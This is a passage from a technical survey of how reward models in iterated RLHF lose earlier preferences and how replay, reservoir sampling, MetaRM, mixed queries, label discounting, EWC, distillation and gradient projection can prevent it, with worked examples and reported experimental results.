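Developers should group held-out comparisons by kind as well as by batch. If poems make up 1% of a batch of 1,000, the test contains only about 10 comparisons of poems, enough to detect only the largest changes. Developers would need to collect a separate test set for abilities they particularly want to keep.

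These records could nearly settle the question for rejection sampling, because the reward model affects the policy only through the answers it picks. Suppose Meta had stored all of version 2's poems and rerun the selection, once with the old reward model and once with the new one. In this invented example, half of version 1's poems rhymed, and the three rows show different possible results.

| Rhyming poems among version 2's answers | Among the old reward model's picks | Among the new reward model's picks | Among version 3's answers | Likely cause |
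| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 60% | 20% | 20% | The new reward model |
| 5% | 15% | 15% | 15% | Too few rhyming poems to choose from |
| 30% | 60% | 60% | 20% | The policy's training on the picked answers |

In the first row, the new reward model does not choose rhyming poems that the old one would have chosen. Meta could call this forgetting only if it also showed that people still preferred the rhyming poems and that the old reward model had been right to choose them. In the last row, both reward models choose many rhyming poems, but version 3 fails to learn from them.

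Ordinary reinforcement learning is harder to analyse after the fact because the reward model influences which answers the policy samples next. Two reward models that score the stored answers almost alike could still lead the policy in different directions. Developers could use the logs to narrow down the possible causes, but to confirm that the reward model was responsible, they would have to repeat the training from the same starting policy and change only the reward model.

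## Keeping, sampling and replaying earlier comparisons

The most direct way to stop a reward model from losing old preferences is to keep training it on the comparisons that taught them. *Replay* mixes stored comparisons into each later round. If s is the share of training that goes to stored comparisons, the reward model minimises

loss = (1 − s) × average loss on new comparisons + s × average loss on stored comparisons

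When s is 0, training uses only the latest round. Under pooling, s rises with each round, and if the rounds are equal in size, it is (k − 1)/k in round k. Developers can instead fix s. The table compares pooling with a fixed share of one half, drawn evenly from all earlier rounds.

| Round | All old comparisons, pooling | Round 1 comparisons, pooling | All old comparisons, fixed share | Round 1 comparisons, fixed share |
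| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 75% | 25% | 50% | 17% |
| 5 | 80% | 20% | 50% | 13% |

If replayed comparisons are fixed at half of the training data, the newest comparisons still make up the other half by the fifth round, compared with only 20% under pooling. However, the share from round 1 shrinks faster than under pooling, because a growing number of old rounds have to fit into the same half. Developers who care about a particular early preference could reserve part of the replay share for it.

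The number of stored comparisons is a separate choice from the share of training given to replay. If a round has 1,000 new comparisons and half of the training examples come from a store of only 100, each stored comparison is used ten times in one pass. The reward model could then memorise those pairs instead of retaining the general preference. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Streaming Generative and Predictive Learning via Stateful Replay* (2025) used a replay share of about one half and a store of about 1,000 examples, and found that replay worked well unless the store was extremely small. Its tasks involved electricity use, flights and images of digits, so these numbers are only a rough guide for preferences.

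### Choosing what to store

*Reservoir sampling* keeps an even sample of everything collected so far, without developers having to know in advance how much they will collect. For a store with room for C comparisons, it works as follows:

1. Store the first C comparisons.
2. When the nth comparison arrives, accept it with probability C/n.
3. If it is accepted, delete a stored comparison at random to make room.

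Every comparison seen so far then has the same chance, C/n, of being in the store. Suppose each earlier comparison had a C/(n − 1) chance of being there before the nth arrived. The new arrival replaces any particular stored comparison with probability C/n × 1/C = 1/n, so each one stays with probability (n − 1)/n. An earlier comparison's chance of being in the store is therefore C/(n − 1) × (n − 1)/n = C/n. After five rounds of 1,000 comparisons, a store of 1,000 holds about 200 from each round.

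An even sample can still lose rare preferences. If only ten round 1 comparisons involved a dangerous medical error, the store would hold two of them on average after five rounds, with about an 11% chance of holding none. Developers can avoid this by dividing the comparisons by region, such as medical questions or invented references, and running a separate reservoir for each.

A store of earlier comparisons could also favour difficult ones. *SuRe* (2025) tested this idea on a language model that learned a series of tasks, updating a store of 300 examples after each task. When training included one stored example for every two new ones, storing the examples the model predicted worst gave a final accuracy of 74.2%, compared with 73.4% for random selection. With one stored example for every 16 new ones, the figures were 68.4% and 66.6%.

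Selecting comparisons by difficulty is riskier for preference data, because a surprising label may be wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are mistakes, and the reward model disagrees with 80 of those and with 90 of the 900 correct ones. If only the disagreements were stored, 47% of the stored labels would be mistakes. Pairs that the previous reward model ranked correctly and the new one misranks are also good candidates for replay, although finding them requires searching a larger archive.

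### Replaying scores, and when to replay

A label records which answer won but not how confident the reward model was. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), which trains a driving policy, uses *dark-experience replay*, which stores the model's earlier response with each example and penalises later departures from it. A reward model could store the gap between two answers' scores, since the scores themselves can shift without changing any prediction. The loss on a stored pair would then be

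label loss + λ × (current gap − stored gap)²

Suppose the gap between an honest answer and one with an invented reference falls from 1.5 to 0.2. The ranking is still correct, and the label loss rises only from 0.20 to 0.60. The squared term rises from 0 to 1.69, so a large enough λ limits the change before the ranking flips. But stored gaps also preserve the old reward model's mistakes. If it was 74% accurate, about a quarter of its stored gaps have the wrong sign, and developers should leave those out.

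Replay can also happen after training on new data. *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (2025) analyses training on the new task first and then revisiting each old one. In its theory, this causes less forgetting than mixing old and new data when the tasks are dissimilar. In the earlier example with two weights, training on C and D left the weights at (−0.2, −1.6) and reversed the ranking of A and B. Revisiting A and B moves the weights to (1, −1.6), which ranks both pairs correctly but changes the gap between C and D from −1.4 to −0.68. Training on both comparisons together until convergence would fit both gaps exactly, so revisiting is more attractive when training has to stop early or the reward model can't fit everything at once.

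### What replay costs

The next table compares costs over five rounds of 1,000 new comparisons, with one pass through the training data in each round.

| Method | Old comparisons stored for round 5 | Comparisons processed over five rounds | Labels collected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latest round only | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Pooling, with a fresh reward model each round | 4,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 |
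| Reservoir of 1,000, with a half share of replay | 1,000 | 9,000 | 5,000 |

Storage is rarely a good reason to discard text. At 5 kilobytes per comparison, the 1.4 million that Meta collected for Llama 2 would take up about 7 gigabytes, less than the weights of a single reward model with 7 billion parameters. Training compute matters more when rounds are frequent. Over 20 rounds, pooling would process 210,000 comparisons and the reservoir method 39,000. Neither method needs extra labels, so replay costs less than asking people to judge old behaviour again.

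### Tests of replay in reward models

Few experiments replay old comparisons to an explicit reward model and also check what it retains. Adding old comparisons helped in *FLoRA*'s co-training experiments, Shi and colleagues' mixtures, and Wolf and colleagues' pooled rounds, but it also made the training set larger in all three cases.

The pooled reward models in *CharacterFlywheel* kept their accuracy on early batches. Their accuracy on batches they had not yet trained on was only about 55–60% for one type of comparison and 50–55% for another, and it rose once a batch joined the pool. The reward models therefore learned something new from each batch without an obvious loss of accuracy on early ones.

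*The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) reports a closely related result for a reward predictor that did not learn from human comparisons. The system learned a series of tasks while replaying its past experience. The researchers measured how much higher the predicted reward was at moments of success than at moments with no reward. On a task that the policy always forgot, the predictor kept 99%, 106% and 101% of this difference in three runs, although the researchers had expected it to forget selectively. It also predicted no reward when the degraded policy failed. Without replay, later training completely overwrote the internal representation on which these predictions depended.

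Most other evidence concerns policies. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on eight tasks in turn. Without replay, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model's performance on earlier tasks fell by an average of 13.9 points. Adding old examples equal to 1% of the new data reduced the drop to 4.3 points. The drop was 2.3 points when those examples used good answers the model had recently written instead of the reference answers. By analogy, replaying a reward model's own stored score gaps might protect it better than replaying labels alone, but nobody has shown this for human preferences.

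*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) replays a policy's earlier successes during reinforcement learning, and *COPR* (2024) uses stored examples to keep a policy close to what was best for earlier preferences. Both methods could stop a policy from forgetting, but neither changes the training data of a separate reward model.

### MetaRM

Old comparisons may also help a reward model score new, unlabelled answers. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, observed that as a policy trained, the reward model's scores for different answers to the same prompt moved closer together, leaving the policy little to learn from. Their method, MetaRM, retrains the reward model on the original comparisons in every round, with an adjustment meant to separate the scores of the new policy's answers.

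They measure this separation on k answers to the same prompt:

spread = (2/k²) × the sum, over all pairs of answers, of 1 / (1 + exp(−|score gap|))

In their experiments k is 5, so the spread is 0.4 if all the scores are equal and approaches 0.8 as the gaps grow. Each step of training then goes as follows:

1. Calculate the spread on a batch of answers from the latest policy.
2. Move the reward model's weights a small distance in the direction that increases the spread.
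3. With these temporary weights, calculate the Bradley-Terry loss on a batch of original comparisons, and its gradient.
4. Go back to the weights from before the second step and apply that gradient to them.

If θ stands for the weights, J for the spread and L for the loss on the original comparisons, the update is

θ′ = θ + η∇J(θ), then new θ = θ − α∇L(θ′)

where η and α are the sizes of the two steps. The new answers need no labels, because the spread depends only on their scores. The original labels alone determine which answer the loss favours.

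Dou and colleagues argue that the reward model learns more from comparisons whose correct ranking also spreads out the new answers' scores, and less from those that have the opposite effect. But the update can do the reverse in a simple case. Suppose a reward model has a single weight, equal to 1, on clarity. The two answers in the original pair differ by one unit of clarity, as do the new answers, and people prefer the clearer original answer. With the weight at 1, the loss gradient would raise it by 0.27α. If the temporary step took the weight to 1.5, the gradient there would raise the original weight by only 0.18α, because the model would already favor the clearer answer more strongly. The adjustment therefore slows the growth of the spread. A neural network may behave differently, but the paper's explanation is less certain than its measurements.

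#### What happened over several rounds

The experiments used Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters. The reward model for dialogue was trained on Anthropic's 161,000 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, and the one for summaries on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. In each round, MetaRM used new answers from the latest policy to update the reward model, and reinforcement learning then continued with it. People compared answers from the policy trained this way with those of the original fine-tuned policy on 100 test prompts. The table gives wins and losses, and the rest were ties.

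| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 48 wins, 20 losses | 44 wins, 17 losses | 54 wins, 30 losses |
| 2 | 63 wins, 9 losses | 65 wins, 8 losses | 57 wins, 31 losses |
| 3 | 72 wins, 6 losses | 69 wins, 2 losses | 63 wins, 22 losses |
| 4 | 68 wins, 5 losses | 65 wins, 12 losses | 77 wins, 16 losses |
| 5 | Not reported | Not reported | 69 wins, 19 losses |

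The policies improved for three or four rounds without any new labels. Wins then fell on all three tasks, whether GPT-4 or people judged. Each fall is small enough to be noise on 100 prompts, but the repeated pattern suggests a real limit. Labels on the first policy's answers may eventually provide too little information about a policy that has changed a lot.

The best round also beat ordinary reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model. People preferred MetaRM's answers by 58 to 18 on harmlessness, 67 to 5 on helpfulness and 54 to 27 on summaries. However, MetaRM went through several rounds, and the main comparisons don't include a policy given as many rounds with a reward model retrained in the ordinary way. Results changed little when Dou and colleagues varied η tenfold, which could mean that the method is robust or that the temporary step matters less than repeating the rounds.

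In each of three rounds of MetaRM, the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from the original data followed nearly the same curve as in ordinary training. This is the result most relevant to forgetting. It is reassuring but not surprising, since the original comparisons stayed in the training data.

After MetaRM, the scores of the new policy's answers were also more spread out. This is an improvement only if the better answers score higher, and the experiments don't measure accuracy on the new answers. Some answers are about equally good, and a reward model that separates them could teach the policy a preference that people don't have. Like the reweighting method of Ackermann and colleagues, MetaRM can't learn about a new kind of mistake that differs in ways no labelled pair has covered.

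### Queries that bring old outputs back

Developers can also prevent narrowing when they collect the data, by drawing the two answers in a query from different policies. In the earlier example, the original policy invents references in 20% of its answers and the current one in 0.1%. If both answers come from the current policy, about 2 in 1,000 pairs compare an invented reference with an honest answer. Taking one answer from each policy raises that to about 200 in 1,000.

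Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, base an algorithm on this kind of query. A *main agent*, the best policy according to all the data so far, writes one answer. A second policy, the *enhancer*, writes the other and is chosen to make the comparison informative. If the existing comparisons are varied enough, the enhancer can be the initial policy. Otherwise, the algorithm chooses an enhancer whose answers differ from the main agent's in the ways that the data leave most uncertain, and limits how far the enhancer can move from the main agent. Every round trains on all the comparisons collected so far.

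The theory assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of features. In a simplified version, if n comparisons differ by one unit in a feature, the uncertainty about its weight is 1/√(1 + n). A hundred comparisons that differ only in clarity reduce the uncertainty about clarity from 1 to 0.1, but leave the uncertainty about invented references at 1. Adding 25 comparisons that differ in invented references reduces the uncertainty about them to 0.2. When the initial policy is the enhancer, the bound on the main agent's shortfall depends on the remaining uncertainty about how the best policy's answers differ from the initial policy's. As the main agent improves, comparing its answers with the initial policy's reduces this uncertainty.

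The guarantee applies to at least one round, not necessarily the last, so the algorithm ends by choosing the policy that performs best on validation data. The guarantee also requires that new comparisons don't greatly outnumber the original ones. Xiong and colleagues cite Llama 2 as a realistic example, since Meta kept about 1.5 million public comparisons in the training mixture while collecting 1.4 million of its own.

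#### What stored labels cannot supply

If both answers in every stored pair come from the same round, replaying those pairs can't determine how early answers should score relative to current ones. Queries that pair an early answer with a current one provide that comparison directly.

Labellers also judge fresh queries by their current standards, and these queries can cover prompts that did not exist in round 1. But the initial policy can't produce examples of faults that only appeared later. If the second policy learned to flatter users and the third stopped, developers would need answers from the second. Xiong and colleagues list, among the practical substitutes for an enhancer, sampling several answers from the current policy and using the best one as the other side of the pair. This doesn't help much either, because for the best of 16 answers the KL divergence from the current policy is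 at most 1.8 nats, so old faults stay rare.

Mixed queries use up labels. If people prefer the current answer 95% of the time, a label carries at most about 0.29 bits of information, compared with 1 bit when preferences are evenly split. Developers may therefore want only a minority of queries to be mixed once the current policy is clearly better. At the fault rates above, 100 mixed queries out of 1,000 would still provide about 22 comparisons between an answer with invented references and an honest one.

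#### The experiment

Xiong and colleagues tested the approach on a 3-billion-parameter language model, using a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human raters. The standard version trained once on about 77,000 comparisons collected in advance. The mixed version started with 25,000 of these and collected 52,000 more over three rounds, pairing responses from the current policy with responses from the initial one.

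| Method | Gold score on familiar prompts | Gold score on prompts from another dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO on comparisons collected in advance | 2.15 | 1.71 |
| Several rounds labelled by a fixed learned reward model | 2.59 | 2.41 |
| DPO with mixed queries over three rounds | 2.67 | 2.46 |

Mixed queries gave the best result, but a method that collected no new gold labels and used a fixed learned reward model to label new answers achieved 0.44 of the 0.52-point gain on familiar prompts. The experiment also has no version in which both answers came from the latest policy, so it can't isolate the value of pairing. The mixed version used DPO, which trains no separate reward model, so it can't show whether a reward model forgets earlier preferences. The insulin and tomato experiments of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues are more direct evidence that the pairing matters, because learning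 was less stable with pairs of current runs than with pairs of current and reference runs.

### When to drop an old label

An old label is outdated if people would now choose the other answer, but it is still valid if only the policy's outputs have changed. A label's age doesn't show whether it is outdated, and neither does a high loss under the latest reward model, since forgetting raises the loss on valid labels too.

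Developers who ask current labellers to judge a sample of old pairs should have two people judge each pair, because people disagree even when preferences are stable. Xiong and colleagues cite agreement of around 70%. If two current labellers agree on 70% of 400 old pairs, but only 60% of the old labels match a current labeller's choice, the preferences or the labelling instructions have probably changed. If both figures are about 70%, the old labels are as good as new ones.

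Discounting labels by age works well when preferences change. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) gives older comparisons less weight in DPO. When preferences drifted, this method's accuracy stayed above 60%, while methods that treated all labels alike fell to around 55%. When preferences were stable, it matched ordinary DPO. Discounting may still be unsafe when queries narrow, even if preferences are stable, because old comparisons may then be the only evidence about a fault.

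#### When only some preferences change

A company might ask for shorter answers while its users still care just as much about accuracy. Dropping all the old labels would then lose their information about accuracy. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (*PEARL*, 2026) call this mix of changed and unchanged preferences *partial stationarity* and propose forgetting selectively.

In their system, a small reward model predicts how a user would rate each of several answers. The system shows the answer with the highest predicted rating plus a bonus for uncertainty. In similar systems, uncertainty only shrinks as ratings accumulate, so the system stops checking preferences that it once learned well. PEARL increases the uncertainty again when its prediction for a user is worse than usual:

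new uncertainty = old uncertainty + η × (prediction error)² × ggᵀ

Here the uncertainty is a matrix over the reward model's features, g is the feature vector of the answer that the user rated, and η is a small constant. The matrix ggᵀ raises uncertainty only in the direction of g. An error of 0.6 adds nine times as much uncertainty as an error of 0.2. If a user's taste in length reverses, the system should become less certain about length and try answers of different lengths, while staying certain about formality. Raising uncertainty in this way doesn't delete any labels.

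The main test used 1,500 people's ratings of answers from 21 language models. After initial training, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy reversed the ratings given by half of these people and continued training with each method.

| Method | Average rating, half the users reversed |
| --- | --- |
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| The same method without restored uncertainty | 0.616 |
| Always showing the answer with the highest predicted rating | 0.601 |
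| Best of three methods that forget everything older than a fixed window | 0.560 |
| Random choice | 0.542 |

With no reversal, PEARL scored 0.681 and always choosing the highest prediction scored 0.684, so PEARL did not help when preferences were stable. With half the users reversed, PEARL's advantage after one pass through the interactions was too small to distinguish from noise. The table shows results after ten passes.

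The experiment reversed every rating of an affected user, including any preference for accuracy, which is a less selective change than the one in the example of length and formality. It therefore mainly tests whether the system can adapt to some users without disturbing its predictions for others. The practical lesson for iterated RLHF is to collect new labels where recent judgements contradict the reward model, and to retire old labels only where the new ones confirm a change.

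#### An analogy from robots

A study of robots shows that keeping or dropping old data indiscriminately can cause problems, but it involves no human preferences. In *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026) trained a simulated two-legged walker to predict the effects of its own movements. They then halved its motor strength, either permanently or in alternation with normal strength. One version replayed the full history, and another replayed only the latest 10,000 steps.

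| Change to the motors | Return with the full history | Return with recent data only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permanently weaker | 177 | 323 |
| Alternating between weaker and normal | 481 | 290 |
| None | 936 | 735 |

Dropping old data helped only when the change was permanent and large. When the motors kept 60% of their strength, keeping only recent data did worse than keeping the full history. In separate runs with permanently weaker motors, 10,000 steps sampled evenly from the full history scored 128, compared with 288 for the latest 10,000 steps and 220 for the full history. The benefit therefore came from removing outdated data, not from storing less.

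Yang and colleagues explain the trade-off with a formula for estimating a single number from old and new measurements:

best weight on old data = (σ²/n_new) / (M² + σ²/n_old + σ²/n_new)

M is how far the true value has moved, σ² is the noise in each measurement, and n_old and n_new are the numbers of old and new measurements. With 4,000 old measurements, 1,000 new ones and σ = 1, the best weight on the old data is 80% if the true value has not moved. Pooling gives the old data the same weight in the fifth round. If the true value has moved by 0.1, the best weight falls to 9%.

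A permanent change to the motors is like a lasting change in what people prefer. A policy that stops producing some outputs is different, because the old labels are still valid, and M is 0 for valid labels of any age. The alternating condition is closer to a policy returning to its early outputs, which makes the old comparisons useful again. Developers who restart the policy from its original checkpoint every round know that it will return to those outputs.

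The analogy is weaker for a reward model that is too simple to fit all the preferences, such as the straight line for length. Valid comparisons of short answers can then make the model worse at ranking long ones, much as outdated measurements would. Dropping those comparisons would help the current policy while its answers stayed long.

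## Limiting changes to what the reward model already knows

Developers can limit what training on new comparisons changes, instead of replaying old ones. They can penalise changes to the weights that earlier rankings depended on, keep the new scores close to the old reward model's, or remove the part of each update that would damage old rankings. (Low-rank adapters and weight averaging also limit change, but without identifying which weights or rankings mattered.) These methods are most attractive to a team that can't keep its old comparisons, for example because of privacy rules, but some need old data too.

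| Method | What it limits | What it needs from earlier rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Changes to important weights | The old weights and an importance value for each |
| Distillation | Changes in score gaps | A frozen copy of the old reward model and some answers for it to score |
| Orthogonal gradient projection | The direction of each update | Stored gradients, or old comparisons at every step |

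### Penalising changes to important weights

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which pulls each weight back towards its old value, and pulls harder on weights that mattered more. For a reward model, the loss becomes

loss = loss on new comparisons + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* its value after the earlier training, Fᵢ its importance and λ the overall strength of the penalty. The importance comes from the Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the log-probability the model gives the labels. It is large if a small change in the weight would change the predictions a lot. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) found that 200 images were enough for a stable estimate in its image-classification experiments. A team could therefore estimate the importances from a sample of comparisons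 at the end of a round and then delete the data.

For a reward model that scores answers by a weighted sum of features, and whose predicted probabilities are right, the importance of a weight is the average of

p(1 − p) × (difference between the two answers in that feature)²

where p is the predicted chance that the first answer wins. In the earlier example with weights on detail and repetition, A and B differed by one unit of detail, and the reward model gave A a 73% chance of winning. The weight on detail therefore has an importance of 0.2. The weight on repetition has an importance of 0, because A and B were equally repetitive.

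Plain training on C and D lowered both weights and reversed the ranking of A and B. EWC penalizes lowering the weight on detail but not lowering the weight on repetition, so training moves the weights from (1, 0) to the true weights, (1, −2.5). The reward model now ranks both pairs correctly without further training on A and B. Any positive λ gives this result if training continues long enough.

EWC works less well when a ranking depends on several weights together. Suppose one old answer was one unit higher than the other in both detail and accuracy. Raising the weight on detail by 0.5 and lowering the weight on accuracy by 0.5 would leave the score gap unchanged, while raising both by 0.5 would widen it by 1. EWC penalises the two changes equally because it treats each weight separately.

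It also gives little protection to weights that support very confident rankings. At p = 99%, p(1 − p) is about 0.01, a twentieth of its value at 73%. This makes sense for small changes, since a confident ranking takes longer to reverse. But the importances describe the reward model only near its old weights, and a long round of training can move it far from them.

After several rounds of training, developers can keep a separate penalty for each round or update a single set of importances. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) kept separate penalties for sequences of up to 15 tasks without scaling problems. However, its networks were policies and probably much smaller than a reward model with billions of weights. Keeping separate penalties for such a model would mean storing two more numbers per weight for each round.

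Zhang and colleagues halved forgetting in their Reddit reward model with *memory aware synapses*, a weight penalty related to EWC that estimates each weight's importance without labels. It lowered accuracy on the new topics by only about 0.1 points. They did not try EWC itself on the reward model.

### Holding score gaps near the old model's

Weights matter only because of the scores they produce, so developers can constrain the scores directly. In *distillation*, one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. Here the new reward model learns from new labels while staying close to a frozen copy of the old one:

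loss = loss on new comparisons + λ × average of (new gap − old gap)²

Each gap is the difference between two answers' scores for the same prompt. Penalising changes to the raw scores would also penalise harmless changes. If the old reward model gives two answers 2 and 0.5 and the new one gives them 5 and 3.5, both models predict that the first answer wins 82% of the time. A squared penalty on changes to the raw scores would be 3² = 9 for each answer, while the penalty on changes to the gap is zero.

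Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the best policy either, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. In the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, adding c multiplies every answer's term by exp(c/β), which cancels because the probabilities must add up to 1. *COPR* uses the same cancellation, splitting each reward into the prompt's average and the answer's advantage over that average. With more than two answers per prompt, developers could likewise subtract each model's average score for the prompt before comparing the two models.

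#### Which answers to use

Replaying stored score gaps, as in dark-experience replay, preserves the reward model's preferences on the stored pairs. A frozen copy of the old model can also score pairs that nobody has stored or labelled, so developers have to decide which answers it should score. In *learning without forgetting*, an older method, the frozen model scores the new examples. This requires no old data, but the old model's scores can contradict the new labels.

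In the example, the old reward model scores C 0.6 above D, while people's choices imply a gap of −1.4. If both targets count equally, training settles halfway, at −0.4, with weights of (0.4, −0.8). The reward model still scores A above B, which is an improvement on plain training. But it gives D only a 60% chance of beating C, when about 80% of people prefer D.

Distilling on A and B instead removes the conflict. The old gap between them is 1, the new labels don't cover them, and weights of (1, −2.5) satisfy both parts of the loss. To get such pairs without keeping any old comparisons, a team could save an early policy, use it to generate new answers, and score them with the frozen reward model. This would also put examples of old faults, such as invented references, back into the reward model's training data without extra human labels. The method would work only as well as the old reward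 model ranks those answers.

### Removing the conflicting part of an update

Orthogonal gradient projection changes the update itself. Let g_new be the gradient of the loss on new comparisons and g_old the gradient on old ones. Training moves the weights against g_new. If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their dot product is negative, and the step raises the loss on old comparisons. The projected gradient is

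g_proj = g_new − [(g_new · g_old) / ‖g_old‖²] × g_old

Suppose g_new is (3, −4) and g_old is (1, 2). Their dot product is 3 − 8 = −5, and the squared length of g_old is 5, so the ratio is −1. Subtracting −1 times g_old from g_new gives the projected gradient, (3, −4) + (1, 2) = (4, −2). Its dot product with g_old is 4 − 4 = 0, so a small step along it leaves the old loss almost unchanged.

| Step of size 0.01 | Change in loss on new comparisons | Change in loss on old comparisons |
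| --- | --- | --- |
| Without projection | −0.25 | +0.05 |
| With projection | −0.20 | about 0 |

Here the reward model keeps 80% of its progress on the new comparisons. In general it keeps a fraction 1 − cos²θ of that progress, where θ is the angle between the gradients. *ONG* (2025) notes that the projected step still lowers the new loss. But if the gradients are exactly opposed, projection leaves nothing and learning stops.

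#### Stored gradients and old data

*Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019) introduced the method for cases where the old data is no longer available. The method stores gradients of the network's outputs on old examples, rather than gradients of its loss, and removes any part of a new update that lies along them. For a reward model, the natural output to protect is the score gap. The gap between A and B changes only with the weight on detail, so projection keeps that weight fixed. Repeated steps on C and D again lead to (1, −2.5).

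Storage is a serious obstacle. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) points out that the memory required grows with the number of stored gradients times the number of weights. At two bytes per number, one gradient of a reward model with 8 billion weights takes 16 gigabytes, and a thousand would take 16 terabytes.

Stored gradients also become outdated as the weights change. Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, proved that the method resists forgetting in the *neural tangent kernel* regime, an idealised setting in which a very wide network's gradients hardly change during training. They also examined where this theory fails in practice and stressed the importance of changes in the kernel. A reward model that trains all its weights over many rounds may be far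 from this idealised setting.

### An image reward model for a stronger generator

*HPSv3++* avoids both problems by recalculating the old gradient at every step from a batch of old comparisons. The original reward model, HPSv3, scores images generated from text prompts. It was trained mostly on images from older generators, and the researchers wanted it to score images from a stronger one, Qwen-Image.

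For the new queries, Qwen-Image generated six images for each of about 185,000 prompts. Annotators picked the best and worst image twice, once for how closely it followed the prompt and once for its aesthetic quality. This resembles a round of RLHF in which every query comes from the latest policy. However, Qwen-Image had not been trained against HPSv3, and the new labels used two standards, while the old ones used a single overall preference.

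In the first stage, the reward model trained once on 191,466 new comparisons. Each step also drew a batch from the 285,000 old training comparisons. The researchers used the new gradient unchanged if its dot product with the old batch's gradient was positive, and projected it otherwise. Before this stage they had moved HPSv3 to a newer underlying model, so the table includes both starting points.

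| Reward model | Old benchmark | New test, aesthetics | New test, following the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original HPSv3 | 76.9% | 74.5% | 73.3% |
| HPSv3 on the newer underlying model | 77.6% | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| After the first stage, with projection | 76.5% | 74.7% | 79.8% |

The reward model lost 1.1 points on the old benchmark while gaining 7.5 and 12.4 points on the new tests. On aesthetics, however, it scored only 0.2 points higher than the original HPSv3, because most of its gain made up for accuracy lost in the move to the newer underlying model.

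Without a result for plain fine-tuning on the same data, it is unknown how much forgetting the projection prevented. It would have prevented most of the damage if plain fine-tuning had lowered accuracy on the old benchmark to 70%, but none if plain fine-tuning had also ended at 76.5%. The researchers used a single pass and a very low learning rate, which may have limited forgetting even without projection.

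Projection may also have changed the updates very little. *HPSv3++* does not report the angles between its gradients or how often projection took effect. If the gradients were as close to right angles as those Bhandari and colleagues measured (a cosine of −0.007), projection would remove only about 0.005% of an update's squared length. If noise from small batches hid a real conflict, projection would remove only a small part of that conflict.

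Small reference batches could also miss rare preferences. If each batch held 16 old comparisons, two on each of the eight processors, a fault that appeared in 1% of old comparisons would be absent from about 85% of batches. In those batches, projection would protect how the reward model ranks that fault only if another old comparison depended on the same weights.

There is less practical reason to use this version because it needs old data at every step. A team that still has the old comparisons can replay them instead, and *HPSv3++* doesn't compare projection with replay. Projection might still be useful if replay slowed learning on the new images, since projection changes an update only when the old and new comparisons conflict.

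#### The second stage

After a second stage of training, accuracy rose to 86.7% on the old benchmark, 79.1% on aesthetics and 88.1% on following the prompt. The 10.2-point gain on the old benchmark is much larger than the earlier loss, but it doesn't show that projection works.

This stage froze most of the network and added two inputs to the reward model, an estimate of how capable the image generator was and the stage of reinforcement learning it had reached. Training used labelled aesthetic comparisons and about 54,000 unlabelled groups of images. On the unlabelled groups, the loss encouraged a wider spread of scores and a consistent ordering of images from different generators.

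The result depended heavily on the component that estimated the generator's capability. Accuracy on the old benchmark was 77.8% when this component was pretrained and frozen, 81.8% when it was pretrained but could keep learning, and 86.7% when it started from random weights. This may be because many pairs in older preference datasets come from two different generators, so a reward model that recognises the stronger generator could pick the better image more often without judging image details any better.

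The finished reward model, HPSv3++, also did reasonably well with SDXL, an older and weaker image generator. The researchers trained SDXL separately against HPSv3 and HPSv3++ and measured how well its images matched detailed prompts. After 500 steps, the score fell from 0.869 to 0.803 with HPSv3, but only to 0.831 with HPSv3++. The update therefore didn't make the reward model worse for this purpose, although neither version improved SDXL on this test.

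### Methods that protect the policy

CPPO, *COPR* and *LifeAlign* mainly protect a policy, although they are often described as ways to retain human preferences. They can stop a policy from losing good behaviour even if the reward model no longer scores that behaviour highly, so they are weaker evidence about how to preserve the reward model itself.

#### CPPO

CPPO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, adds a distillation penalty to reinforcement learning. The usual penalty would compare the old and new policies' probabilities for every possible next token. For 512 summaries of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this means storing 1.28 billion probabilities. CPPO compares only the tokens that the policy actually wrote, which requires 25,600:

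retention penalty = (log p_new − log p_old)²

CPPO then sets how much each summary counts towards learning and retention. A summary's probability or score is high if it is at least 0.85 standard deviations above average, and low if it is at least that far below.

| Probability of the summary | Score | Weight on learning | Weight on retention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | Raised | Raised |
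| High | Low | Raised | Lowered |
| Low | High | Raised | Lowered |
| Low | Low | Lowered | Lowered |

CPPO therefore gives the most protection to high-scoring summaries that the policy already tends to write. The current reward model assigns the scores, and the derivation assumes that it scores old summaries much as the previous one did. If the reward model has forgotten an old preference, CPPO could protect the wrong behaviour. This makes CPPO a poor substitute for protecting the reward model, which Zhang and colleagues did separately with their weight penalty.

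The next table compares ways of training the policy on the two sets of Reddit posts. Every method uses the same protected reward models, and the gold reward model scores the results.

| Policy training | Change on relationship posts | Final score on other posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | −0.080 | 2.69 |
| With EWC | −0.040 | 2.82 |
| With learning without forgetting | −0.030 | 2.83 |
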